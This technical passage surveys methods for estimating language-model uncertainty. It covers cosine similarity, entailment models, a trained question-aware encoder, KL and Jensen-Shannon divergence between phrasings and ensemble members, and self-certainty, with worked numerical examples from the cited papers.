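With a general sentence encoder, cosine similarity detects factual disagreement only weakly. Such an encoder places texts by topic and wording. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their four words, and the fourth is an Australian city in both. The two answers contradict each other if someone asked which city is the capital, but they are equivalent if the task is to sort texts into geography and sport. The encoder's input doesn't include the question, so nothing in it indicates which comparison matters.

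In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 correct answers, changing only the key fact in each. For instance, one rewrite named Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Using Sentence-T5, a general encoder, the average cosine similarity between each original answer and its rewrite was 0.91.

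### How a changed fact gets lost

In the running example, three answers name Canberra and two name Sydney, with an assumed similarity of 0.95 within each group and 0.60 between the groups. If the similarity between groups is 0.91 instead, the average over the ten pairs is (4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.91) / 10 = 0.926. SEU, which is one minus the average cosine, falls from 0.26 to 0.074, although the answers still split three to two. With the same encoder, five answers that all named Canberra would score 0.05, so the disagreement adds only 0.024.

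Suppose, as a simplification, that an embedding has two perpendicular parts, one for the fact and one for everything else, and that different facts are also perpendicular. If two answers differ only in the fact and have a cosine similarity of 0.91, the fact makes up only 9% of each embedding's squared length. Two answers that agree on the fact share that 9%, but they are still less similar overall than the contradictory pair if the cosine similarity between their remaining parts is below 0.90.

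Differences in wording can easily be that large. Hoche and colleagues also compared full-sentence answers with bare names, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris", and the average Sentence-T5 similarity was only 0.36. Suppose all five Australian answers are correct, but three are sentences and two are "Canberra". With a similarity of 0.95 within each format and 0.36 between them, SEU is 0.40. These five answers agree, but their SEU is far higher than that of the five that split between two cities.

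### When the order survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an encoder that gives contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91 could still work well if it gave agreeing answers 0.95.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, provide some evidence that cosine similarity can rank a paraphrase above a contradiction. They collected pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that reversed the verdict on a claim, usually by changing a number or a name. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, then checked which sentence of the pair a general encoder placed closer to the paraphrase. The contradicting sentence was closer in only 1.2% of 3,932 tests.

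This test favours cosine similarity, because each paraphrase is derived from the sentence it agrees with and keeps much of its wording, while sampled answers are not derived from one another. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a disagreeing pair scores higher than an agreeing pair. Two affirmative versions of a long sentence about grant funding, which differed by two words, had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Inserting "not", so that funding "may not be available", gave a similarity of 0.98.

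Even if cosine similarity is lower for contradictory answers than for paraphrases within each question, it may not separate uncertain questions from certain ones. AUROC compares scores between questions, and some questions allow more varied wording than others. A question with five differently phrased correct answers can therefore get a higher uncertainty score than one with contradictory answers in a fixed format. Cosine similarity should work best when the answers to every question have roughly the same length and form.

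Banerjee and Usbeck raise the more basic objection that cosine similarity cannot express contradiction even in principle. Two paraphrases can both contradict a third sentence without contradicting each other. If high similarity meant contradiction, both paraphrases would have to lie close to the third sentence and therefore to each other, which would wrongly mark them as contradictory. This objection applies to a search engine that looks for contradictions among the highest scores, but not to an uncertainty score, which treats low similarity as the sign of disagreement. Two nearby paraphrases can both be far from a third sentence. The uncertainty score works only if the encoder puts enough distance between answers that state different facts.

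### Hidden states and entailment models

Researchers who can inspect the language model sometimes use its hidden states (the vectors it computes internally for each token) instead of a separate encoder. Hoche and colleagues used the state at the last token of each answer and found that it depends heavily on how the answer ends. Pairs of right and wrong answers with identical endings, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film", had an average similarity of 0.87.

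Entailment models are sensitive to extra detail. When Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, the average probability of entailment across both directions was 0.29.

The table shows these results and those for the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained as a remedy. They say each test used 1,000 pairs, but their appendix lists 491 for the hidden-state test because few sampled answers met its conditions. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

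| Pairs of answers | Should match? | General encoder | Hidden states | Entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 | – | – | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | – | 0.87 | – | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | – | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Yes | 0.36 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |

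The table has gaps because, in each of the first three tests, Hoche and colleagues chose pairs to expose a weakness in one comparison function and reported no results for the other two. The figures therefore show that each function can fail, but not which fails most often on ordinary answers.

The 0.29 in particular is weak evidence of typical performance, because Hoche and colleagues selected the most extreme difference in length for each question. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an estimated accuracy of 94% for entailment-based grouping on questions from the same source, Natural Questions, which is also the source of NQ Open. The audit covered 100 questions, with ten answers each from Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged whether each group contained one meaning and whether different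 groups had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgements.

Extra detail doesn't fully explain the 0.29 either. If the longer answer reliably implied the shorter one, the entailment probability in that direction would be close to 1, and the average of the two directions could not fall much below 0.5. The entailment model must often have assigned a low probability even in that direction. Bare names such as "Charles Darwin" may be one reason, if the model was given them without the question.

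### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues address this problem by changing the embeddings while keeping cosine similarity. Their encoder takes the question and one answer as input, averages the token vectors and scales the average to length one. Building the similarity matrix for twenty answers took about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than a second for the entailment model.

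To train the encoder, they sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions in NQ Open. Another language model compared every answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. For 1,720 questions there were at least two right answers and one wrong one, enough to form a triplet. Each triplet has a right answer a (the anchor), a second right answer p (the positive) and a wrong answer n (the negative). The training loss is

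loss = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2).

If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.95 and the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.91 to the anchor, the loss is 0.16. The loss reaches zero only when the first similarity is at least 0.2 higher than the second. Since all three answers address the same question and often share most of their wording, the encoder can't separate them by topic.

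Most of the improvement came from using wrong answers to the same question as negatives. Without training, the encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training with negatives from other questions raised it to 0.705, and training with wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. When Hoche and colleagues trained only on pairs of right answers, without negatives, the mean AUROC fell to 0.650.

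In the running example, suppose the trained encoder gives agreeing answers a similarity of 0.80 and contradictory ones 0.45, as in the table. The SEU is then 0.41 for the three-to-two split and 0.20 for full agreement. These values are much further apart than the 0.074 and 0.05 from the general encoder.

Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on six models, three that answer text questions and three that answer questions about images. Each model answered three question sets. For each of the 18 combinations of model and question set, they compared seven existing scores with versions that used the new encoder. The new version had the higher AUROC in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best new version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best existing score.

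The count of 126 somewhat overstates the breadth of the evidence. Several of the scores are close variants, and the test counts the new cosine score twice, once against the general encoder and once against hidden states. Eighteen comparisons involve token entropy, which doesn't compare answers. Three of the six losses were for token entropy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and the other three were for graph-kernel entropies on a set of adversarial image questions. But the new encoder beat the general one in all 18 combinations when both used the same summary rule. Because the two had the same architecture and starting weights, this is good evidence that training improved the comparison function.

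The advantage over entailment models is harder to interpret. Hoche and colleagues didn't limit the length or form of answers, so the wording varied widely, and entailment models perform poorly on such answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, was 0.49, about the same as chance. The gap might be smaller if all the answers were brief. The encoder was also trained on thousands of correctness labels, though none came from the test sets.

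### Did the encoder learn equivalence or correctness?

With those labels, training rewards the encoder for grouping right answers together and separating them from wrong ones. The encoder could do this by learning to recognise correct answers, without learning whether two answers agree. It would then be useful for catching errors, but it would no longer measure dispersion.

Hoche and colleagues argue that their encoder learned equivalence, because it never receives a label as input and the loss depends only on similarities between answers. This argument is inconclusive because the labels determine which similarities the training increases. Their direct evidence is two pairs of sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" had a similarity of 0.975, and the same sentences with "Madrid" in place of "Paris" had 0.980. In this example, the encoder did place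 wrong answers that agree close together. But the sentences in each pair contain the same words, so almost any encoder would score them as similar.

A more informative test would compare two different wrong answers, such as Madrid and Rome. An encoder that captures equivalence should place them far apart, but one that captures correctness might place them close together because both are wrong. The training triplets never contain two wrong answers, and every pair in the diagnostic tests includes at least one right answer.

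Banerjee and Usbeck's results suggest the concern is realistic. They trained encoders to find contradictions, then replaced each query's learned representation with an average one, which removed most of the information needed for a comparison. On benchmarks with contradictions written by GPT-4, their model still kept 79–95% of its gain over plain cosine similarity, because it had learned to recognise contradictions by the style of a single passage. Wrong answers from a language model could also have a recognisable style, such as being vaguer than right ones. Hoche and colleagues don't report a comparable control.

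Some indirect evidence supports them. When they retrained the encoder on answers alone, without the questions, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742. Nobody can tell whether a bare "Paris" is correct without knowing the question, so most of the gain probably doesn't depend on judging correctness. Full-sentence answers often repeat the question, though, which weakens this argument. Also, an encoder that put all wrong answers together would give a low uncertainty score to a question with twenty different wrong answers. If that were common, AUROC should have been lower. Equivalence is therefore the more likely explanation, but the published tests don't rule out a mixture of detecting equivalence and judging correctness.

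The training method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which isn't always true. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compiled 131 questions with many acceptable answers, one of which has 722 answers with distinct meanings. If the training data include such questions, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to correct answers that differ in meaning.

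### Clustering embeddings without an entailment model

A general encoder may be good enough if the answers are short and each is embedded with its question. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) join each answer to its question and embed the result with an existing encoder. They then cluster the embeddings and compute semantic entropy from the clusters, without an entailment model.

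The clustering algorithm, K-medoids, builds each cluster around one of the answers. The method tries different numbers of clusters and favors solutions whose clusters are compact and well separated. It rejects a solution if the average distance from any cluster's answers to its central answer exceeds a threshold. For embeddings of length one, the distance between two answers is √(2 − 2cos). In a cluster of two answers, the central answer's distance to itself is zero, so the average is half the distance between the two, or 0.16 for a cosine of 0.95 and 0.21 for a cosine of 0.91. The threshold must fall in the narrow gap between these values to accept the first pair and reject the second.

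Raveendran and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for every combination of model and question set, choosing the value with the highest AUROC in cross-validation. The average threshold ranged from 0.11 for Falcon 7B to 0.23 for Llama 2 7B Chat. Applying the method to a new model would therefore require answers already marked right or wrong.

The method had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy in 16 of the 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. The average gain was only about 0.005, and the reported uncertainty of each result was 0.02 to 0.04. This supports the paper's more modest claim that clustering embeddings can replace an entailment model with little loss. Three of the four combinations where the method had a lower AUROC used arithmetic word problems, whose answers often differ only in a number.

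The prompts asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and the method may depend on their brevity. The procedure splits the answers into at least two clusters unless all their embeddings are practically identical. Ten copies of "Canberra" get an entropy of zero, but ten differently worded sentences that all name Canberra would be split into at least two clusters.

### Implication and contradiction

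Even a perfect test of equivalence misses some relations between answers. "In the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" don't mean the same thing, but the first implies the second and both can be true. Cosine similarity can't represent this relation because it gives the same value in either order. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) return to the entailment model and use the one-way implications and contradictions that semantic entropy discards.

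Their Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU) first groups equivalent answers as semantic entropy does. It then keeps only the most specific groups, those that no other group implies. Each of these receives its own probability plus that of every group it implies, and the method rescales the totals to add up to one. If H is the entropy of the result and c is the share of pairs of remaining groups that contradict each other, then

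LGU = (1 + c) × H.

The table compares it with semantic entropy on the Australian answers and two versions of the earlier birthplace example.

| Five answers | Semantic entropy | LGU |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 3, Sydney 2 | 0.673 | 1.346 |
| New York 3, Brooklyn 2 | 0.673 | 0 |
| New York 3, Brooklyn 1, Manhattan 1 | 0.950 | 1.386 |

LGU separates the first two cases. Brooklyn implies New York, so only Brooklyn remains, with a probability of one and a score of zero. That score is misleading if the person was born in Queens, because the "Brooklyn" answers are then wrong. In the last case, the score is too high. Brooklyn and Manhattan each receive the probability of the three "New York" answers and end up at 0.5, which gives a higher score than an outright disagreement between Canberra and Sydney.

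LGU can also handle long answers without training a new encoder. If an answer names Darwin and adds a publication date, it implies the shorter answer that only names him, so LGU doesn't count the extra detail as disagreement. This works only when the entailment model detects the implication.

Dong and colleagues tested LGU with eight models on four question sets. Its largest gain over semantic entropy was for Falcon 7B Instruct on Natural Questions, where AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.752. Kernel Language Entropy, which already gives partial credit for one-way implication, reached 0.732 there. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.05. The average AUROC ranks were 1.54 for LGU, 1.63 for Kernel Language Entropy and 3.08 for semantic entropy. Kernel Language Entropy therefore achieves most of the improvement over semantic entropy without the new formula.

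One-way implications appeared among the answers to 64% of questions in TriviaQA and 93% in SQuAD. LGU's gains tended to be larger where these implications were more common (correlation 0.57). Dong and colleagues also checked the entailment model for consistency. When it predicted that A implies B and B implies C, it also predicted that A implies C 97.0% of the time. When it predicted that A contradicts B, it also predicted that B contradicts A 92.8% of the time. A consistent model can still be wrong, and a missed or false implication changes which answers LGU keeps.

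## What can KL divergence compare, and what does each comparison measure?

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, not two individual answers, so a researcher has to choose a second distribution to compare with the model's own. Researchers usually choose the same model's distribution under a different phrasing of the question, the distributions of other models, or the uniform distribution, and each comparison measures something different.

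Comparing a batch of answers with a second batch from the same model and prompt is not useful, because both come from one distribution. The divergence of a distribution from itself is zero, so any divergence between the batches is sampling noise. If a model names Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4, two batches of five answers contain the same number of Canberras only about a quarter of the time. When the first batch has three Canberras and the second has four, the KL divergence of the first from the second is 0.10 nats.

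Some scores borrow the name for a narrower calculation. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, turn the entropy H of the sampled answers into a single probability, exp(−H). They compare it with g, the probability of the answer that the model gives when it takes the likeliest token at every step:

score = exp(−H) × log(exp(−H) / g).

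This score is a single term from the sum that defines a KL divergence. Unlike a full KL divergence, it can be negative. For example, it is −0.08 when H = 0.673 and g = 0.6. Combining it with semantic entropy still raised the average AUROC from 0.671 to 0.769 across 22 pairings of model and question set. The gain may simply come from g, the probability of the answer being judged, which semantic entropy leaves out.

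### Answers to two phrasings

Asking a question in two ways gives two distributions that can really differ. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and "Which city is Australia's capital?" ten times, with these results:

| Phrasing | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Let P be the shares under the first phrasing and Q the shares under the second. Then

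D(P ‖ Q) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.373 nats,

and D(Q ‖ P) is 0.405. D(P ‖ Q) is the average strength of evidence, as a log-ratio of probabilities, that one answer drawn from P gives for P over Q. Melbourne contributes nothing because its share is the same in both rows.

Neither phrasing has a better claim to come first, so most researchers use Jensen-Shannon divergence here. It compares each distribution with their average M, which in this case is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1):

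JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)].

The entropy of the average distribution is 0.943 nats and the average of the two entropies is 0.850, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the difference, 0.093. It measures how much information one answer gives about which phrasing produced it. The minimum is zero, and at the maximum of log 2 (0.693 nats), a single answer would be enough to identify the phrasing.

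Entropy rises only from 0.80 to 0.90 between the first phrasing and the second, although the most likely answer switches from Canberra to Sydney. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different distributions can have the same entropy. Jensen-Shannon divergence detects the switch but doesn't show which phrasing works better, because swapping the two rows would not change it.

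A difference of 0.093 could also be noise. The standard check is a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic G is twice the total number of answers times the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the batches are of equal size:

G = 2 × 20 × 0.0935 = 3.74.

If the phrasing made no difference, G would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of distinct answers, and would exceed 3.74 about 15% of the time. That approximation is poor for counts this small, but the exact probability can be calculated. Of the 184,756 ways to divide these twenty answers into two batches of ten, 24% give a G at least as large. On either calculation, ten answers to each phrasing do not establish that the phrasing changes the answers.

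The random divisions have an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.063, so noise alone produces, on average, a divergence two-thirds as large as the observed one. If twenty answers to each phrasing had produced the same shares, G would have been 7.48 and the probability about 2%. A researcher would need about 26 answers to each phrasing to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% level.

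*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) estimates answer distributions from repeated runs in this way and recommends attaching error estimates from multinomial sampling theory or the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gives language models physics problems in four renderings and defines a measure that averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the six pairs of renderings. It compares this measure with the share of pairs whose final answers differ, which is simpler but misses changes in confidence when the top answer stays the same. Its main measure is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, which must already be known. It uses this measure because estimating whole distributions takes more resources and adds error.

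Multiple-choice questions don't require sampling, because the probabilities of the option letters give the distribution directly. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses these probabilities to compare more than two distributions at once. It finds the distribution closest to all of them on average and reports their mean divergence from it. The paper gives a maximum of about 0.46 for two options, reached when a model flips completely from one to the other. The printed formula would give 0.22 nats or 0.31 bits. The reported values are evidently square roots, since the square root of 0.22 is about 0.46. Some software returns this square root under the name Jensen-Shannon distance. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and either all or none are square roots.

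Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare phrasings of a question before the model answers it. In *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model reword each question, then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and the rewording at each layer of the network. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the system treats it as a sign of likely hallucination and looks for outside documents. They chose Jensen-Shannon over KL divergence because it is symmetric and bounded.

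### Zero counts and small samples

KL divergence becomes infinite when the second distribution gives zero probability to something that occurs in the first. If the one Melbourne answer under the second phrasing had been Sydney instead, Q would be (0.3, 0.7, 0). D(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, D(Q ‖ P) would be 0.62, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.15. A count of zero in ten draws is weak evidence that an answer is impossible, because an answer with a true probability of 0.1 is missing from ten samples 35% of the time. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) treats such missed answers as a central weakness of ordinary sampling. Its method replaces the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, then reweights the resulting answers to correct for this deliberate search.

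A common fix is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before computing the shares. The result depends heavily on the constant. In the altered example, D(P ‖ Q) is 0.31 if the constant is 1, 0.40 if it is 0.5 and 0.81 if it is 0.01. Smoothing also requires a list of every possible answer, even those in neither batch, and no such list exists for an open-ended question. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing because the average distribution gives some probability to every answer in either batch.

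It still has an upward bias. Sampling error pushes two estimated distributions apart even when the true ones are equal, and a divergence cannot fall below zero to compensate. For K possible answers and n samples in each batch, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two batches from the same distribution is approximately

(K − 1) / (4n).

With three answers, this gives 0.05 for ten samples, a little below the 0.063 from the random divisions, and 0.005 for a hundred samples. A simple correction is to subtract the average of the random divisions, which leaves only about 0.03 of the original 0.093.

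The bias grows with the number of distinct answers, which is a problem for ranking questions by divergence. A question with widely scattered answers will show a larger divergence between phrasings even if the phrasing has no effect. The divergence may then predict errors, but partly because it reflects how scattered the answers are, which ordinary measures of dispersion already capture.

If the answers are full sentences and all twenty are worded differently, the two batches share no identical answers, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.693 whether or not the answers differ in meaning. The answers therefore have to be grouped by meaning first, with both batches grouped together so that "Canberra" is the same group in each. Any errors in the function that compares meanings carry over into the divergence.

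### Next-token distributions along a text

Researchers who can read token probabilities can estimate the KL divergence between two models without counting answers. There are too many possible texts to list, so they sample texts from the first model and average log(p(y)/q(y)) over the samples, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of text y under the first and second models.

The earlier pair of models give Canberra probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and their true divergence is 0.31. A "Canberra" sample contributes log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, and a "Sydney" sample contributes log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. The average approaches 0.31 over many samples, but a single sample's contribution is always far from that value and is usually negative.

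Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise with the chain rule for KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = E[ Σₜ D( p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ],

where E is the average over texts drawn from p. At each position in a sampled text, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence between those two distributions is a finite sum and can be computed exactly. Adding it up along the text gives an estimate that is correct on average, never negative, and at least as precise as the simple one. In the one-token example it gives 0.31 whichever city the sample names.

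They tested the chain-rule method on GPT-2, an early language model, by comparing the model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The divergence between the two versions was 6.76 nats. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for the chain-rule method. With ten samples per prompt, these fell to 0.05 and 0.03. A popular alternative that forces every estimate to be positive did much worse, with a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54 at one sample per prompt.

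Those small deviations are for an average over 512 prompts, but an uncertainty score has to work for a single question. If the errors for different prompts are independent, the typical error for one prompt is about 23 (√512) times as large. For the chain-rule method, that is roughly 2.5 nats with one sample and 0.7 nats with ten samples.

Like the entropy of whole texts, this divergence counts differences in wording as well as in fact. It also grows with the length of the text, so researchers often divide by that length. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, provide a yardstick in bits per byte. They estimated divergences from the probabilities that models assign to the same 10,000 existing texts, averaging 972 bytes each:

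| Models compared | Divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 (median) |

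Even 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits over a text of average length, so a total that isn't divided by text length can look very large for nearly identical models. The rows come from different sets of models, so close comparisons between rows are unreliable. Overall, though, they show that two training runs of one model are far more alike than two models of different types.

The same calculation can show where in a text two models disagree. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) generates text with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, feeds it to the 30-billion-parameter version, and highlights the tokens where their predictions differ. The paper also defines the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions, but finds the larger model's entropy sufficient for its classification tasks.

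### Members of an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that could each plausibly perform the same task, typically copies of one network trained from different random starting points. If they give different distributions for the same input, the training data did not determine the prediction. Their disagreement is the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) gives three ways to measure this disagreement with KL divergence. Let pₘ be the distribution of member m, and let p̄ be the pooled distribution, which is the average of pₘ over all members.

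- Mutual information (MI) is the average of D(pₘ ‖ p̄), from each member to the pool.
- Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the average of D(pₘ ‖ pₖ) over all ordered pairs, with each member also paired with itself.
- Reverse mutual information (RMI) is the average of D(p̄ ‖ pₘ), from the pool to each member.

They are related by

RMI = EPKL − MI.

Suppose the two rows of the Australian table came from two models answering one phrasing, making P and Q the ensemble members. MI is 0.093, the same as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because the formulas are identical for two members. EPKL is (0 + 0 + 0.373 + 0.405)/4, or 0.195, and RMI is EPKL minus MI, or 0.101. The arithmetic is the same as in the phrasing example, but the divergence now reflects doubt about the model instead of sensitivity to the prompt.

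Only mutual information fits into an exact division of the total:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + MI.

Here the entropy of the pool, 0.943, is the sum of the members' average entropy, 0.850, and 0.093 from their disagreement. Reverse mutual information is more practical to estimate because it averages over texts drawn from the pooled distribution, and an ensemble already generates such texts when it produces an answer. Mutual information averages over texts drawn from each member separately, which takes extra computation. Malinin and Gales also estimate mutual information from the pooled texts, which takes less computation, but that estimate does not converge to the true value however many samples they take.

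They trained ten translation networks on English to German and asked two different questions of the scores. One was whether high uncertainty picks out poor translations of ordinary news sentences. The other was whether it picks out inputs that the system should never have received, namely English with the words shuffled, or sentences already in German or French. These are the results when all the measures use the chain rule:

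| Task | Measure of success | Entropy of the pool | MI | EPKL | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding poor translations | PRR | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.263 | 0.256 |
| Recognising shuffled English | AUROC | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Recognising German input | AUROC | 0.408 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| Recognising French input | AUROC | 0.271 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.748 |

Entropy did worse than chance at detecting German and French inputs. The networks copied the foreign words into the output with high confidence, so entropy was lower than for proper English. Small differences between the networks' predictions were still enough to detect these inputs. Disagreement offered no advantage for finding poor translations, where the best measure was the pooled model's length-normalised log-probability of its own translation, with a PRR of 0.458. Ensemble divergence is therefore better at detecting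 unfamiliar inputs than at detecting mistakes on familiar ones.

Running ten networks takes a lot of computation. Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, train one network to predict how the ensemble's raw token scores vary, then draw artificial members from that prediction. This network detected unfamiliar inputs better than the original ensemble, by up to about 10% in AUROC. With large language models, one can obtain members with less computation by freezing one network and training several small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes the mutual information among such adapters at every token and scores a text by averaging the highest 7% of these values. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library, offers all three of Malinin and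 Gales's measures for single tokens and for whole texts.

Ensemble members that take little compute to train tend to be alike. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that models which share more of their training before they branch apart disagree less, by a predictable amount. It concludes that LoRA ensembles, whose members share almost all of their training, are much less diverse than independently trained ones.

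Their paper pools the members' distributions by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling, then measures the average KL divergence from the pool to the members. For P and Q this average is 0.100, close to both the mutual information and the reverse mutual information. It equals the members' average loss minus the pool's loss, where loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer. In the Australian example, that difference is 0.100 whether the correct answer is Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne, so the divergence does not indicate which answer is right. Errors that all the members share remain in the pool's loss, and no measure of disagreement can detect them.

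In the public model families tested, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by 24% to 37% and the estimated loss from shared errors by 42% to 53%. Disagreement should therefore account for a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as models get larger. The estimate of shared-error loss depends on how much of the text is inherently unpredictable, for which the study has only bounds.

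There are two further objections to using mutual information as a measure of ignorance. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) reports an argument by Wimmer and colleagues that it measures conflict between models. If two ensemble members both give Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5, the mutual information is zero, although neither ranks the correct answer higher. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that mutual information can also shrink towards zero on any input when each member is itself an average over many models, because all the members approach the same average. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees, and argues that a large network can act as such an ensemble. If so, low disagreement among large models would be partly due to their size.

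Aichberger and colleagues define the epistemic uncertainty of the model in use, with distribution p, as the average of D(p ‖ p̃) over other models' distributions p̃, weighted by how plausible each model is given the training data. Total uncertainty is this average plus the semantic entropy of the model in use. This definition suits anyone who has to rely on a particular model. However, they consider the average especially hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters, and measure only the entropy.

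### Distance from the uniform distribution

The uniform distribution u is always available as a comparison, because it gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the probability 1/V. The divergence of a next-token distribution p from it is

D(p ‖ u) = log V − H(p).

The KL divergence of a model's next-token distribution from the uniform distribution equals log V minus the entropy, where V is the vocabulary size. Since log V is fixed for a given model, this divergence ranks tokens by uncertainty in the same order as entropy and adds no information.

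Reversing the order gives a different measure. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define self-certainty at one token as

D(u ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σⱼ log(V × p(j)),

and average it over the tokens of a response. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likeliest tokens dominate. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how close to zero the model pushes the thousands of tokens it considers implausible. A vocabulary of four is enough to show that the two can disagree:

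| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | D(p ‖ u) | Self-certainty, D(u ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 2.42 |

The model is more certain in the first row if certainty is measured by entropy, and in the second if it is measured by self-certainty. In the first row, one token has 91% of the probability. In the second, two tokens split almost all of it evenly, and the others have close to zero.

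Kang and colleagues adopted self-certainty because it worked best in their tests. They had Llama 3.1 8B generate up to 64 responses to each mathematics problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 responses only when they used self-certainty; with entropy and the other measures, it levelled off or declined after 16. The other measures also favoured longer responses, while self-certainty was nearly independent of length.

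Choosing the most common answer still worked better than choosing by self-certainty when a problem had one definite answer. On the MATH set with 64 responses, accuracy was 63.4% for the most common answer, 56.7% for the most self-certain response, and 49.1% for the first usable response. A vote that gave more weight to more self-certain responses reached 64.1%. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where every response is different and so there is no most common answer. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies it to single steps of reasoning, choosing the most self-certain of several proposed steps each time. With similar amounts of generated text, this equalled or beat voting in several settings.

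Choosing among responses to one question is a harder test than spotting difficult questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions that have ten responses each, of which nine are right for the first question and one for the second. If every response to the first question scores 1 and every response to the second scores 0, the AUROC over all twenty is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help choose a response.

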